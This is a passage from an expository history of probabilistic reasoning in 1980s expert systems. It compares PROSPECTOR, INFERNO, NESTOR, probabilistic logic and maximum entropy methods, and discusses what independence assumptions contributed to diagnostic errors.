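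Simple Bayes gets this example right because it doesn't assume the readings are independent given "not medium". Johnson concludes that methods may be useful if they assume independence only given each hypothesis, but are too restrictive if they also assume it given each hypothesis's negation. Glymour says that Judea Pearl and Jin Kim had already recommended dropping the assumption about negations, because the remaining assumption was more realistic and allowed efficient updating.

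### How large were the errors?

A false assumption can still give good answers. Yadrick and colleagues, at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, measured PROSPECTOR's errors by simulation. They randomly generated 800 small networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one yes/no conclusion. Each network was a complete joint distribution with eight cells, so they could calculate the correct answers. They also took the numbers PROSPECTOR needed from this distribution, which removed errors of human judgement. The two pieces of evidence were unconditionally independent in half of the networks and associated in the other half.

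The team gave each piece of evidence five new probabilities, from 0 to 1, making 25 cases per network. When the evidence was uncertain, they defined the correct answer by minimum cross-entropy, which gives the evidence its new probabilities while changing the rest of the distribution as little as possible.

They kept only 139 of the 800 networks, or 3,475 cases. In those 139, the probability of the conclusion with exactly one piece of evidence lay between its probability with neither and its probability with both. The error is the difference between PROSPECTOR's probability and the correct one:

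| Evidence | Networks | Average error | Largest error in each network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outright | 66 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Associated | 73 | 0.022 | 0.083 |

The small average error of one or two percentage points excludes the 661 networks that PROSPECTOR handled worst, where its errors often exceeded 50 percentage points. In some of them, one piece of evidence supported the conclusion by itself, but the two pieces together counted against it. Yadrick and colleagues regarded such cases as outside the program's domain and left them out to make the test conservative.

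The team's filter would also have excluded the second imaginary town, where a patient with both symptoms is less likely to be ill than a patient with only one. The published averages therefore leave out the most damaging kind of dependence. They also don't measure how common it is in geology. Four probabilities in random order would pass the filter one time in six, or about 133 networks in 800, so the number excluded mostly reflects how the computer generated the tables. A specialist who chooses evidence for a rule probably produces fewer cases that fail the filter.

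The "independent" networks, where the average error was 0.014, generally did not meet PROSPECTOR's assumptions either. As the previous section explained, two findings that both bear on a conclusion cannot be independent overall and also independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. In one of the team's examples, each piece of evidence has a probability of 50%, and the conclusion has a probability of 10% when neither piece is present, 50% when one is, and 90% when both are. PROSPECTOR gives 84.5% when both are present, which is 5.5 points too low.

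The error grew with the strength of the evidence. Yadrick and colleagues remark that the program was most accurate in trivial cases, where the conclusion was about equally likely whether the evidence was true or false. In their more realistic example, a conclusion has a prior probability of 5%. Two rare pieces of evidence, with probabilities of 1% and 2%, raise it to 60% and 70% separately and to 95% together. If the geologist is certain of both, PROSPECTOR's formulas give 98.5%, close to the correct 95%. If the geologist is 50% sure of each, they give 84%, but the correct answer is 57%.

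That large error arose because PROSPECTOR turned an uncertain observation into a likelihood ratio and then multiplied that ratio as if the observation were definite. False independence assumptions did not cause it. If we change the example so that the assumptions hold exactly, while keeping the prior and the effect each piece of evidence has on its own, the correct answer falls to 53%, but the program still gives 84%.

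Yadrick and colleagues also solved each network with the rule for "and", which takes the smallest probability, and the rule for "or", which takes the largest. Multiplying the ratios was the most accurate method in 119 of the 139 networks, the "and" rule in 14 and the "or" rule in six. The "and" rule did well only when the conclusion was about equally likely in all three situations where a piece of evidence was missing. With even small departures from this, multiplying the ratios was more accurate than the "and" rule.

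### PROSPECTOR against other methods

Wise and Henrion compared several methods on a set of rules for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor, and PROSPECTOR's did comparatively well. In the test they report in detail, its average error on the intermediate steps of the reasoning was 0.10, against 0.24 for MYCIN's method and 0.36 for fuzzy set theory, which combines degrees of membership in vague categories. But these results come from one set of rules and four test cases.

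A wider comparison was less favourable to PROSPECTOR. In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise (1986) tested six methods on 36 small sets of rules, scoring 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for random guessing and −1 for the worst possible answer. A method that simply assumed conditional independence given the conclusion was the most robust. Its lowest average score on any set was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for MYCIN's method. PROSPECTOR's method was one of three that did worse than random guessing on some sets.

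The most robust method also multiplied likelihood ratios, so it relied on the same independence assumptions as PROSPECTOR. It treated uncertain evidence and joint conditions differently, which suggests that PROSPECTOR's worst scores came from its other formulas. The standard of comparison may have favored the most robust method, because Wise filled in whatever the rules left unstated using maximum entropy, which chooses the distribution that adds the least further information and often produces independence. However, some of the 36 sets had strong correlations built in.

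System builders could object that nobody used theoretically exact numbers in such formulas, because they adjusted the numbers until the program worked. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems* (1987), Wise, Perrin and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the best numbers for each method on 109 random networks, this time without excluding any. PROSPECTOR's average error was 0.047. A plain linear equation, which adds a fixed weight for each piece of evidence, had an error of 0.048 and used three numbers, compared with PROSPECTOR's seven.

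An "independence model" reached 0.006. It assumed that the two pieces of evidence were independent of each other, but it also stored a separate probability of the conclusion for each of their four combinations. PROSPECTOR stored no probability for the combination of both pieces, so it had to calculate one. Four probabilities are easy to supply, but the number needed doubles with each additional piece of evidence.

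People also had to supply the numbers. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989) trained 60 volunteers to diagnose a fictitious machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine was faulty 90% of the time when both readings were high, 20% when only one was, and 10% when neither was. Each volunteer then built a small expert system with one of six methods, adjusted it until satisfied, and ran it on 30 test cases.

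When the readings agreed, all six methods were right in 84% to 93% of cases. When one reading was high and the other normal, the PROSPECTOR systems were right in only 26%, compared with 74% for the independence model. During training, the volunteers who used PROSPECTOR had been no more likely than the others to diagnose a fault from mixed readings. But the strengths they gave their rules were much too high, and Vaughan and colleagues found no support for any other explanation of the failures.

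Again, the independence assumptions did not cause the problem. If the likelihood ratios come from the machine's true probabilities, multiplying them as PROSPECTOR does gives a 32% chance of a fault when one reading is high. The true chance is 20%, but both figures lead to the same diagnosis, that the machine is working.

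## What can be concluded without assuming independence?

PROSPECTOR gave every conclusion a single probability, so it had to assume something about how its pieces of evidence were related. A program can avoid such assumptions by giving a range instead, from the lowest to the highest probability that fits the available information. These bounds are correct whenever the inputs are, but they can be too wide to be useful. In the 1980s some researchers built systems that reasoned with bounds, and others looked for a principled way to choose one value from the range.

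### The price of caution

The simplest bounds are named after the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens alone. And if A fails to happen with probability 1 − P(A) and B with probability 1 − P(B), the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the two. So

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B),

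with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Similarly, the probability that at least one event happens lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum, or 1 if the sum is more than 1. Nobody can improve on these limits without further information, because for each limit there is some arrangement of the events that reaches it.

Without assuming independence, two events with a probability of 0.9 each occur together with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Independence would give 0.81. For ten such events, independence gives 0.35, but the bounds run from 0 to 0.9. Each event fails to occur a tenth of the time. If no two fail at the same time, one of them is always failing, and the probability that all ten occur is 0. If all ten always fail together, the probability is 0.9.

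The range is much narrower when the events are nearly certain. With ten events of probability 0.99, it runs from 0.90 to 0.99. For rare events the bounds are also close together, but they may still be useless. The two pumps in the second section each break down on one day in 1,000, so the bounds allow both to break down on the same day anywhere from never to one day in 1,000. That range doesn't help an engineer decide whether to install the second pump.

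Diagnosis suffers in the same way, as the range of 18% to 100% for a patient with both symptoms in the imaginary towns showed.

PROSPECTOR took the upper Boole-Fréchet limit as the probability of "A and B", and the lower limit as the probability of "A or B". Quinlan objected that the first was the most optimistic estimate and the second the most pessimistic, although both follow from the same assumption that A and B overlap as much as possible. Grosof (1985), in *An Inequality Paradigm for Probabilistic Knowledge*, proposed keeping the formulas but treating their results as limits. If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has a probability of 0.5, a program can safely conclude that the probability of both being true is *at most* 0.3.

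### INFERNO

Quinlan built INFERNO at the Rand Corporation as an inference network that assumed nothing about how its propositions were related. Quinlan's case against assuming independence relied on the overlapping evidence described earlier and on the proof by Pednault, Zucker and Muresan, which Glymour and Johnson later refuted. But the main argument did not need the proof. Quinlan preferred weaker conclusions to ones that might rest on a false assumption, because any error in the weaker conclusions would come from the data and not from the program.

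Quinlan also thought a single probability leaves out too much information. A value of 0.5 might be accurate to within 0.001 or only to within 0.3, and it might reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all.

INFERNO stored two bounds for each proposition A: t(A), a lower bound on the probability that A is true, and f(A), a lower bound on the probability that A is false. The probability of A therefore lay between t(A) and 1 − f(A). Both bounds started at 0, which allows any probability, and the program raised them as information arrived. If the bounds added up to more than 1, the information was contradictory.

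The program's rules for raising the bounds depended on how propositions were linked. These are the main ones, written for two propositions S1 and S2:

| Relation | Rules |
|---|---|
| A supports S: if A is true, S has a probability of at least X | t(S) ≥ X × t(A); f(A) ≥ 1 − [1 − f(S)] / X |
| A means "S1 and S2" | t(A) ≥ t(S1) + t(S2) − 1; f(A) ≥ f(S1); t(S1) ≥ t(A); f(S1) ≥ f(A) − [1 − t(S2)] |
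| A means "S1 and S2", which are independent | t(A) ≥ t(S1) × t(S2); f(A) ≥ 1 − [1 − f(S1)] × [1 − f(S2)] |
| A means "S1 or S2" | t(A) ≥ t(S1); f(A) ≥ f(S1) + f(S2) − 1; t(S1) ≥ t(A) − [1 − f(S2)] |
| A means "S1 or S2", which are independent | t(A) ≥ 1 − [1 − t(S1)] × [1 − t(S2)]; t(S1) ≥ 1 − [1 − t(A)] / f(S2) |

Whenever a bound rose, the program checked every rule that used it and raised other bounds if necessary. Information could travel in either direction between evidence and hypothesis, whereas PROSPECTOR's links worked only one way.

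Unlike the systems Quinlan had criticised, INFERNO let users declare independence when they had grounds for it, and would then give tighter bounds. But it used independence only within the relation where it was declared. Suppose A supports B with a strength of 0.7, and the user has declared A and B independent in a rule about "A and B". Independence means that A makes no difference to B, so B must have a probability of at least 0.7 whether or not A is true. INFERNO would not derive this bound. Its bounds followed from the information it was given but were not always the tightest possible.

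INFERNO also had no way to accumulate evidence. If two separate findings each support a disease with a strength of 0.6, and a patient has both, the rules give a lower bound of 0.6, the same as for one finding. MYCIN's formula would give 0.84. Without assuming independence, the bound cannot be higher than 0.6, because the second finding may repeat the first.

### Five propositions

Quinlan illustrates the rules with five propositions, A to E. C means "A and B", with nothing known about how A and B are related. E means "C or D", where C and D are independent. B also supports E with a strength of 0.8.

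Suppose a user enters a probability between 0.55 and 0.65 for C, so that t(C) is 0.55 and f(C) is 0.35. C requires both A and B, and E is true whenever C is, so A, B and E must each have a probability of at least 0.55.

Then the user learns that B has a probability of 0.9. Three more conclusions follow:

- A has a probability of at most 0.75. C is false at least 35% of the time, and B can account for only 10 of those percentage points, so A must be false at least 25% of the time.
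- E has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.
- D has a probability of at least 0.2. E is false at most 28% of the time, and this happens only when C and D are both false. C is false at least 35% of the time, so by independence D can be false at most 0.28 / 0.35, or 80%, of the time.

If the user had not declared C and D independent, the lower bound for D would have been only 0.72 − 0.65, or 0.07.

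If the user now adds that E has a probability of at most 0.5, the information becomes contradictory. B supports E with a strength of 0.8, so B could have a probability of at most 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, but the user has already put it at 0.9. INFERNO marks the affected propositions and searches for changes that would restore consistency, listing the smallest first. The smallest change here is to raise the limit on E from 0.5 to 0.72. Another is to weaken the rule from 0.8 to 0.556 and raise the limit on E to 0.55. PROSPECTOR could not have detected such a conflict, because it accepted any combination of probabilities for the evidence.

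### The oil-rig comparison

Quinlan tested INFERNO on a published case from AL/X, the oil-rig program that used PROSPECTOR's method. A vessel called a separator had shut down because of high pressure. A scrubber inlet valve had closed, and an indicator showed that the relief valve had opened. There was a 90% probability that a chart showed the pressure had reached the level at which the relief valve should open. A test of the pressure controller had almost certainly found no fault. AL/X had to weigh five possible faults.

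To translate AL/X's rules, Quinlan worked out how probable each conclusion would be if its evidence were certain and nothing else were known. For example, AL/X set the prior probability that the closed inlet valve was causing the high pressure at 0.002, and a rule multiplied the odds by 5,000. This gives odds of about 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.909, which Quinlan used as the strength of the INFERNO rule.

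INFERNO immediately reported a contradiction. One of the translated rules gave a faulty pressure controller a probability of at least 0.231 if the pressure was high. But the test had found no controller fault, and the program treated its probability of 0.0002 as zero. It followed that the pressure could not have been high, although the chart said it was. INFERNO's first suggestion was to raise the probability of a bad test result from 0 to 0.204. Quinlan accepted this as plausible, because the user had entered the result as −4 on a scale from −5 to 5, which expresses some doubt. After the change, the two programs compared as follows:

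| Possible fault | AL/X | INFERNO |
|---|---|---|
| Closed inlet valve caused the high pressure | 0.909 | 0.802 to 0.883 |
| Faulty pressure controller | 0.057 | 0.204 |
| Relief valve opened too early | false | 0 to 0.118 |
| Short circuit in the relief valve's solenoid | false | 0.059 to 0.199 |
| Short circuit in the relief valve's switch | false | 0.033 to 0.199 |

Both programs rank the same cause first, but AL/X gives it a probability of 0.909, which is above INFERNO's upper limit of 0.883. Quinlan attributes the disagreement partly to the changed input, and the printed run of INFERNO supports this. The upper limit comes from the adjusted test result. If the controller is faulty with a probability of at most 0.204, and high pressure would make that probability at least 0.231, then the pressure is high with a probability of at most 0.204 / 0.231. If Quinlan had entered 0.231 instead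 of 0.204, the upper limit would have been 1, and AL/X's figure would have been within INFERNO's range.

The lower limit shows what the independence assumption contributed. High pressure had two signs, the shutdown and the chart. INFERNO used only the stronger one, the chart, which gave high pressure a probability of at least 0.882. Multiplying this by the rule's strength of 0.909 gives the lower limit of 0.802 for the leading cause. AL/X multiplied the effects of both signs as if they were independent. By its own figures, this made high pressure almost certain, so the leading cause received the full 0.909.

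Quinlan warns that the systems are not strictly comparable, because a rule means something different in each. In AL/X, the rule "high pressure gives a faulty controller a probability of 0.231" describes what to believe if one knows only that the pressure is high. A good test result can then lower the figure without contradiction. INFERNO treats 0.231 as a minimum that must hold whatever else is known.

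INFERNO's bounds are guaranteed only if no further evidence can weaken a rule, which qualifies the claim that INFERNO makes no assumptions. In the second imaginary town, 31% of people with a fever have the disease, but only 21% of people with both a fever and a cough do. If a user entered the first figure as a rule, INFERNO would give a lower bound of 31% for a patient with both symptoms, which is above the true figure. The condition that no further evidence can weaken a rule is semantic modularity, and Heckerman and Horvitz found that uncertain rules usually lack it.

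INFERNO did not need the prior probability of each hypothesis, and it ran the oil-rig case in about three seconds on a minicomputer. Quinlan also tried it on carburettor faults, transport planning and several of PROSPECTOR's models. It did relatively badly only at judging an opponent's poker hand, where some prior probabilities can be calculated and a Bayesian program could have used them.

A month later, Quinlan's *Consistency and Plausible Inference* (1982) described a problem that suited neither program. It consisted of ten partly contradictory statements about stocks, bonds, taxes, interest rates and the deficit. A PROSPECTOR-style program gave five plausible-looking forecasts that together contradicted one of the more reliable statements. INFERNO was also unsatisfactory, so Quinlan proposed a third system, Ponderosa, which looked for a consistent set of statements to believe and ignored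 the rest.

### Probabilistic logic

INFERNO checked one relation at a time, which made it fast but could leave its bounds looser than necessary. Nilsson, who had worked on PROSPECTOR, showed in *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) how to find the tightest bounds by considering all the statements at once.

The method lists every combination of truth values that is logically possible and calls each a set of possible worlds. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. For example, let "the pressure is high" have a probability of 0.9 and "if the pressure is high, the valve is open" a probability of 0.8. What is the probability that the valve is open? There are four kinds of world:

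| Pressure high | If high, then open | Valve open | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.7 |
| true | false | false | 0.2 |
| false | true | true | x |
| false | true | false | 0.1 − x |

The "if" sentence is false only when the pressure is high and the valve is shut, so that world has a probability of 0.2. This leaves 0.7 for the other world with high pressure, and 0.1 for the two worlds without it. The information doesn't determine how to divide the 0.1 between them. The valve is open in the 0.7 world and in one of these two, which can have any probability from 0 to 0.1, so the probability that the valve is open is between 0.7 and 0.8.

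In general, if P has a probability of p and "if P then Q" one of r, the probability of Q is between p + r − 1 and r. The bounds widen quickly as the premises become less certain. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, they are 0.1 and 0.6. (The "if" here is the one used in logic, which counts as true whenever P is false. It differs from the conditional probability of Q given P, which in the table is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78.)

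Larger problems work the same way. The unknowns are the probabilities of the worlds, and each given probability is the sum of some of them. Finding the largest or smallest possible total for another sentence is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which the conditions and the quantity to maximise or minimise are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The largest and smallest totals are the tightest bounds that the information allows.

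The difficulty is the number of unknowns, because n sentences can produce 2^n kinds of world. Nilsson considered the direct method impractical with even a dozen or so sentences. Twelve sentences can produce 4,096 unknowns, which modern computers handle easily, but thirty can produce more than a billion. Nilsson suggested an approximation that starts with the world in which every sentence with a probability of at least 0.5 is true and the rest are false. It then adds worlds that differ from the first in one sentence, then two, and so on, for as long as computing time allows. Nilsson had not yet tested this on large examples.

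Later work explained why a complete solution is hard. Even deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent includes, as the special case where every probability is 1, the older problem of deciding whether a set of sentences can all be true together. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) credits Fagin and colleagues with proving in 1990 that the consistency problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case in time bounded by a power of the problem's size would therefore make it possible to do the same for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody has found one.

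Many cases are easier than the number of worlds suggests. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that if k probabilities are consistent, some distribution that fits them gives a positive probability to at most k + 1 worlds. So thirty consistent probabilities need only 31 worlds out of a possible billion, although finding the right 31 may be hard. Column generation starts with a few worlds and adds others only when they would improve the solution, so it never writes out the whole list.

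Researchers still use the approach. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) applies a variation of Nilsson's problem to structured argumentation, in which rules link assumptions to conclusions, and still counts the amount of computation required as a key shortcoming. The 2018 paper instead considers a weaker logic, which allows fewer inferences but which linear programming can decide in polynomial time. INFERNO had similarly produced looser bounds in order to run faster.

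### Cooper's causal graphs

In *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming*, Cooper kept the linear programs small by using medical knowledge to divide the problem. Cooper's program, NESTOR, diagnosed disorders that raise blood calcium. It represented diseases, findings and intermediate states as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. For example, an overactive parathyroid gland raises the level of a hormone, which raises blood calcium, which affects urine calcium and the patient's alertness.

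NESTOR split the graph into levels, with every cause above its effects. It then calculated the probability of each level given the levels above it. Within a level, it treated effects as independent if no causal link connected them or their immediate causes. Effects that shared a cause formed a group, for which the user could either assume independence or ask for bounds.

In Cooper's example, a cause produces one effect with a probability of 0.6 and another with a probability of 0.5. The three yes/no variables have eight combinations, whose probabilities are the unknowns. The figure of 0.6 becomes the equation

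P(cause and first effect) = 0.6 × P(cause),

in which each side is a sum of unknowns. The figure of 0.5 becomes a similar equation. The quantity to bound is the probability of both effects given the cause, which is a ratio of two sums, so Cooper divides everything by P(cause) to make it linear. The bounds are 0.1 and 0.5, and independence would give 0.3.

A doctor can narrow the range by supplying any other probability that involves the same variables. There are 98 possible probability expressions for three yes/no variables, and a linear program can use whichever ones are available. It can also use weaker knowledge, such as whether two things tend to occur together. Grosof points out that causal knowledge often shows this even when the strength of the relationship is unknown. If a doctor knows only that the two effects are positively related given the cause, the range shrinks to between 0.3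 and 0.5.

The ranges widen again when the program combines groups, because it multiplies the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. Three groups like the one in the example would give a range from 0.001 to 0.125. If the final ranges for two diagnoses overlap, NESTOR cannot determine which is more likely. Cooper preferred an inconclusive result to a precise one that might be wrong.

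NESTOR still relied on independence assumptions, but a causal graph gave a reason for them. The assumptions fail if the graph leaves out an important cause. Cooper maintained that even then the results would be at least as accurate as if the program had treated all findings as independent. This is likely but not certain, since errors can cancel out. In one of Warner's heart cases, double counting happened to favour the correct diagnosis.

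### Maximum entropy

Bounds do not tell a doctor or geologist which single probability to act on. Kurt Konolige, who worked on PROSPECTOR at SRI, proposed choosing one distribution from all those that fit the available information. The rule is to take the one with the greatest entropy, which for worlds with probabilities p1, p2 and so on is

H = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + …).

Entropy is greatest when all worlds are equally probable and zero when one of them is certain. Maximising it therefore spreads probability as evenly as the information permits. In the valve example, the rule divides the remaining 0.1 equally between the two worlds without high pressure, so the probability that the valve is open is 0.75. Nilsson observes that the answer is always midway between the bounds for this kind of inference.

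Unlike PROSPECTOR's formulas, the maximum entropy rule always gives a coherent set of probabilities if the inputs are consistent, and it can take account of a known dependence. Without such information, it often makes events independent. If all that is known about two events is that each has a probability of 0.9, the rule gives a probability of 0.81 that both occur. If the inputs are how common a disease is and how common each symptom is among the ill and the well, the rule makes the symptoms conditionally independent. It would therefore give the same answers as simple Bayes in both imaginary towns, including the wrong answer in the second.

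Quinlan called the approach powerful and interesting but raised three objections. First, the chosen distribution may be wrong, and it is more likely to mislead if the range of possible distributions is wide. Second, the calculation is feasible only if the problem breaks down into small overlapping groups of propositions and every condition is linear, and the linearity requirement prevents a user from declaring two propositions independent. Third, the answer can depend on wording. A proposition about which nothing is known gets a probability of 0.5, but rewriting it as the conjunction of two unknown propositions lowers that to 0.25, because it is then true in one of four equally probable worlds instead of one of two.

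Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give an example in which a stated probability doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose that half of all birds fly. If the program's basic terms are "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives an unknown object a probability of 1/2 of being a bird. If the terms are "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possibilities (a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, or something that isn't a bird), and the probability rises to 2/3.

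Defenders of maximum entropy have answered the charges that it can be wrong and that it depends on wording. On the first charge, *Entropic Inference* (2012) replies that such errors are a warning that "reasoning with incomplete information is a risky business", not a flaw in the method. Hunter, in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, argues that we want to go beyond the given information as little as possible, and that entropy correctly measures how far we go.

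Dalkey, in *Inductive Inference and the Representation of Uncertainty*, offers a more practical defence. Suppose a forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened, and knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set. For the usual kinds of set, the maximum entropy forecast's worst-case average score is higher than any other forecast's. This justifies the rule for someone who wants protection against the worst case, but it does not make the forecast accurate in any particular case.

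Dalkey also shows that the rule can discard evidence if a program applies it too late. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it, and the prior probability of the disease is completely unknown. After a positive result, the probability of disease could still be anything from 0% to 100%, so the rule gives the most even choice, 50%. It also gives 50% after a negative result, so the test makes no difference. Dalkey avoids this by applying the rule to the test and the disease together, before the result is known.

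Hunter addresses the problem of wording by treating maximum entropy as a way to revise an existing distribution, with the equal probabilities as a prior that someone has already assumed. On this view, 0.5 and 0.25 differ because they come from different priors, and the revision rule is not at fault. The difficulty then lies in choosing the prior, which Hunter accepts that maximum entropy cannot supply.

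Halpern and Koller give a stronger reply by proving that sensitivity to wording is not peculiar to maximum entropy. If a method ignores irrelevant information and never changes its answer when the problem is reworded, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows from the inputs by logic and the rules of probability. Such a method cannot treat two unrelated propositions as independent by default. Knowing only that at least 90% of birds fly, we cannot deduce anything useful about red birds, because the red ones could be the exceptions. Halpern and Koller therefore accept some dependence on wording and look for methods whose answers stay the same under a limited range of sensible rewordings.

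Grosof recommends calculating the bounds as well as the maximum entropy value. In the valve example, the value is 0.75 and the bounds are 0.7 and 0.8, so the data nearly determine the answer. A proposition about which nothing is known gets a value of 0.5 with bounds of 0 and 1, so that value comes entirely from the maximum entropy rule.

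## Was independence the main reason AI researchers turned away from probability?

INFERNO, NESTOR and the maximum entropy methods kept probability and changed how programs used it, but many AI researchers had already given it up or had never taken it up. In 1983 Charniak reported that most people working on AI in medicine rejected Bayesian statistics. In 1986 Henrion listed nine objections to probability, including unrealistic independence assumptions, but counted dependent evidence among the issues that had so far attracted less attention.

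If findings really were conditionally independent given each disease, only some of the nine objections would disappear. Sorting the objections by whether they would disappear helps show how much of the resistance came from the independence assumption. Henrion did not sort them this way, and some of the entries are debatable.

| Objection | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| Probability needs too much data or too many expert judgements | Partly: fewer numbers, but each still needs a source |
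| It can't express ignorance or vagueness | Yes |
| It doesn't separate reasons for and against | Partly: each finding would have its own fixed weight |
| Its reasoning is hard to explain | Partly, for the same reason |
| It can't express imprecise language | Yes |
| It requires unrealistic independence assumptions | No |
| It takes too much computation | Mostly not, if patients have one disease each |
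| People do not reason that way | Yes |
| The choice of method makes little difference | Yes |

### Numbers that nobody has

Henrion traces the attack to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who in 1969 dismissed probability as "epistemologically inadequate". They were designing a logical language in which a program could reason about actions, such as looking up a telephone number and dialling it. They accepted that the language would eventually need statements about probabilities, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence. It was unclear to them how to give a sentence about "all" or "some" things a number that matched how strongly people believed it. They also thought the information needed to assign numbers was not ordinarily available.

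Neither complaint concerns independence. Assuming independence would have eased the shortage of information by reducing the numbers needed for fifty findings and twenty diseases to 1,019, but someone would still have had to supply those 1,019 numbers.

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) attributed the complaint about data to the frequency interpretation of probability. Under that interpretation, the probability of an infection given certain symptoms is the proportion of earlier patients with those symptoms who had the infection. If there were no such patients, the probability is undefined. If there was only one, and that patient had the infection, the next patient with those symptoms is certain to have it too. Cheeseman, like Henrion, treated a probability as a degree of belief, which a specialist can state without records.

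This reply works for a single number, but it doesn't reduce how many numbers a program needs, and neither a specialist's judgement nor a hospital's counts can supply a billion of them. Cheeseman accepted that the known probabilities usually leave the rest undetermined. He filled the gap with maximum entropy, of which conditional independence is the most common case, so this answer to the data objection brought the independence assumption back.

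Cheeseman defended the assumption as the only consistent one for someone who knows nothing about how the findings interact. It also provides a neutral baseline. If its predictions turn out wrong, the program's builder has discovered an interaction and should add it. In the second imaginary town, a program assuming independence would expect 57% of people with both fever and cough to be ill. The true figure is 21%, and the error would soon show up because almost a quarter of the town has both symptoms. For rare combinations, the discrepancy could go unnoticed for years.

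Researchers also worried about missing priors, because a program needs a prior for each disease however the findings are related. Charniak thought that doctors knew these only to within a few orders of magnitude, but that leaving them out was worse because it amounted to calling all diseases equally common. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) note that mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rare, can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, so the diagnosis may depend on the priors. Cheeseman replied that the exact priors matter little when there is extensive new evidence. That is true of separate pieces of evidence, but ten findings that repeat one another should count no more against a prior than one finding does.

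### Charniak's defence

Charniak set out to explain the limitations of Bayesian statistics, but wrote that "the more I pressed, the less important the limitations seemed to be". He answered three objections: Bayesian statistics needs an impossible number of parameters, only absurd independence assumptions can reduce that number, and it works only for patients with a single disease. He accepted the first objection but denied that the independence assumptions needed to overcome it were absurd.

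For a disease d and two symptoms, Charniak's formula was

P(d | s1 and s2) = P(d) × P(s1 | d) × P(s2 | d) / [P(s1) × P(s2)].

The numerator assumes that the symptoms are independent given the disease. The denominator assumes that they are independent in the whole population, which is almost always false. But the denominator is the same for every disease, so an error in it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor and doesn't change how a program ranks the diseases.

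The first imaginary town shows this. For a patient with fever and cough, the denominator should be 0.084, but the formula uses 0.26 × 0.24, or about 0.062. It therefore gives the disease a probability of 77% instead of 57%, and its absence 58% instead of 43%. The two probabilities add up to 135%, but their ratio is still the correct 4 to 3.

Charniak concluded that programs should not base decisions on the absolute values. This is a real limitation, because Gorry and Barnett's program used those values to decide when to stop testing, and Cheeseman points out that decision analysis requires absolute probabilities. If exactly one hypothesis is true, a program can correct the values by scaling them to add up to 100%, but Charniak had chosen this form of the theorem because it allows a patient to have several diseases.

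Independence given a disease is more reasonable, but Charniak conceded that a false assumption here could change the ranking. In the example, hardening of the arteries can damage the heart so that blood backs up into the lungs, a condition called left heart syndrome. A patient with one lung symptom probably has the syndrome and so is likely to have other lung symptoms.

Invented figures show how assuming independence can change the ranking of diseases. Suppose that 20% of patients with hardened arteries have left heart syndrome, and that each of two lung symptoms occurs in 80% of those with the syndrome and 5% of those without it. Each symptom then occurs in 20% of all patients with hardened arteries. Multiplying these rates implies that 4% have both symptoms, but the true figure is 13%. Now suppose that an equally common disease causes each symptom in 30% of its patients, independently,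 so that 9% have both. For a patient with both symptoms, simple Bayes makes this other disease more likely than hardened arteries, by 9 to 4. The correct calculation makes hardened arteries more likely, by 13 to 9.

Charniak's remedy was to add the syndrome to the program as an intermediate state. The program works out how probable the syndrome is given the symptoms, and then how probable the disease is given the syndrome:

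P(disease | symptom) = P(disease | syndrome) × P(syndrome | symptom).

This requires the symptom to be evidence for the disease only through the syndrome. In the example, multiplying separately for patients with and without the syndrome restores the figure of 13%. The method needs one extra number, the probability of the disease given the syndrome, which can account for the dependence among any number of lung symptoms. Doctors already explained such cases causally, and Charniak noted that most AI programs did too. Warner's group later used the same method in Iliad.

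Some symptoms, such as two heart murmurs, are not independent even given heart disease, and Charniak's medical informant knew of no natural intermediate state that would explain why. Doctors simply learn which murmurs occur together. For these cases Charniak borrowed MYCIN's rules with several conditions, which give one number for a whole group of symptoms. He admitted that MYCIN handled these rules poorly when one of the symptoms was unknown.

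Charniak conceded most on the single-disease restriction. Listing every combination of diseases separately, as Warner had done with a few heart defects, was impractical. Independence among the findings would not have helped much, since a program covering every combination of twenty diseases would still need about 53 million probabilities for fifty findings that were conditionally independent given each combination. Charniak proposed using Bayes' theorem to rank the diseases and then following INTERNIST-I's procedure. That program took the leading disease, compared it with others that explained roughly the same symptoms, and asked for tests to choose between them. It then removed the winner, its rivals and the symptoms it explained, and repeated the process on what was left. Charniak admitted that this procedure owed nothing to Bayesian statistics, but saw no conflict between the two.

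Charniak's most general argument in the paper is that "wild non-independence of symptoms" will "kill any scheme whatsoever" for diagnosis. A program given a new symptom must revise its estimate of how likely each disease is. If the size of that revision depends drastically on exactly which other symptoms the patient has, the program needs a number for every combination, and nobody has those numbers.

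The faults that others found in MYCIN's certainty factors and Dempster's rule support this. INFERNO is a partial exception, because its bounds allowed for any dependence among the findings, but as a result they were often too wide to use. Henrion scorned the claim that fuzzy set theory avoids assumptions about dependence, comparing it to a new settler in Alaska dealing with the winter by adopting the language of an equatorial tribe that has no word for snow.

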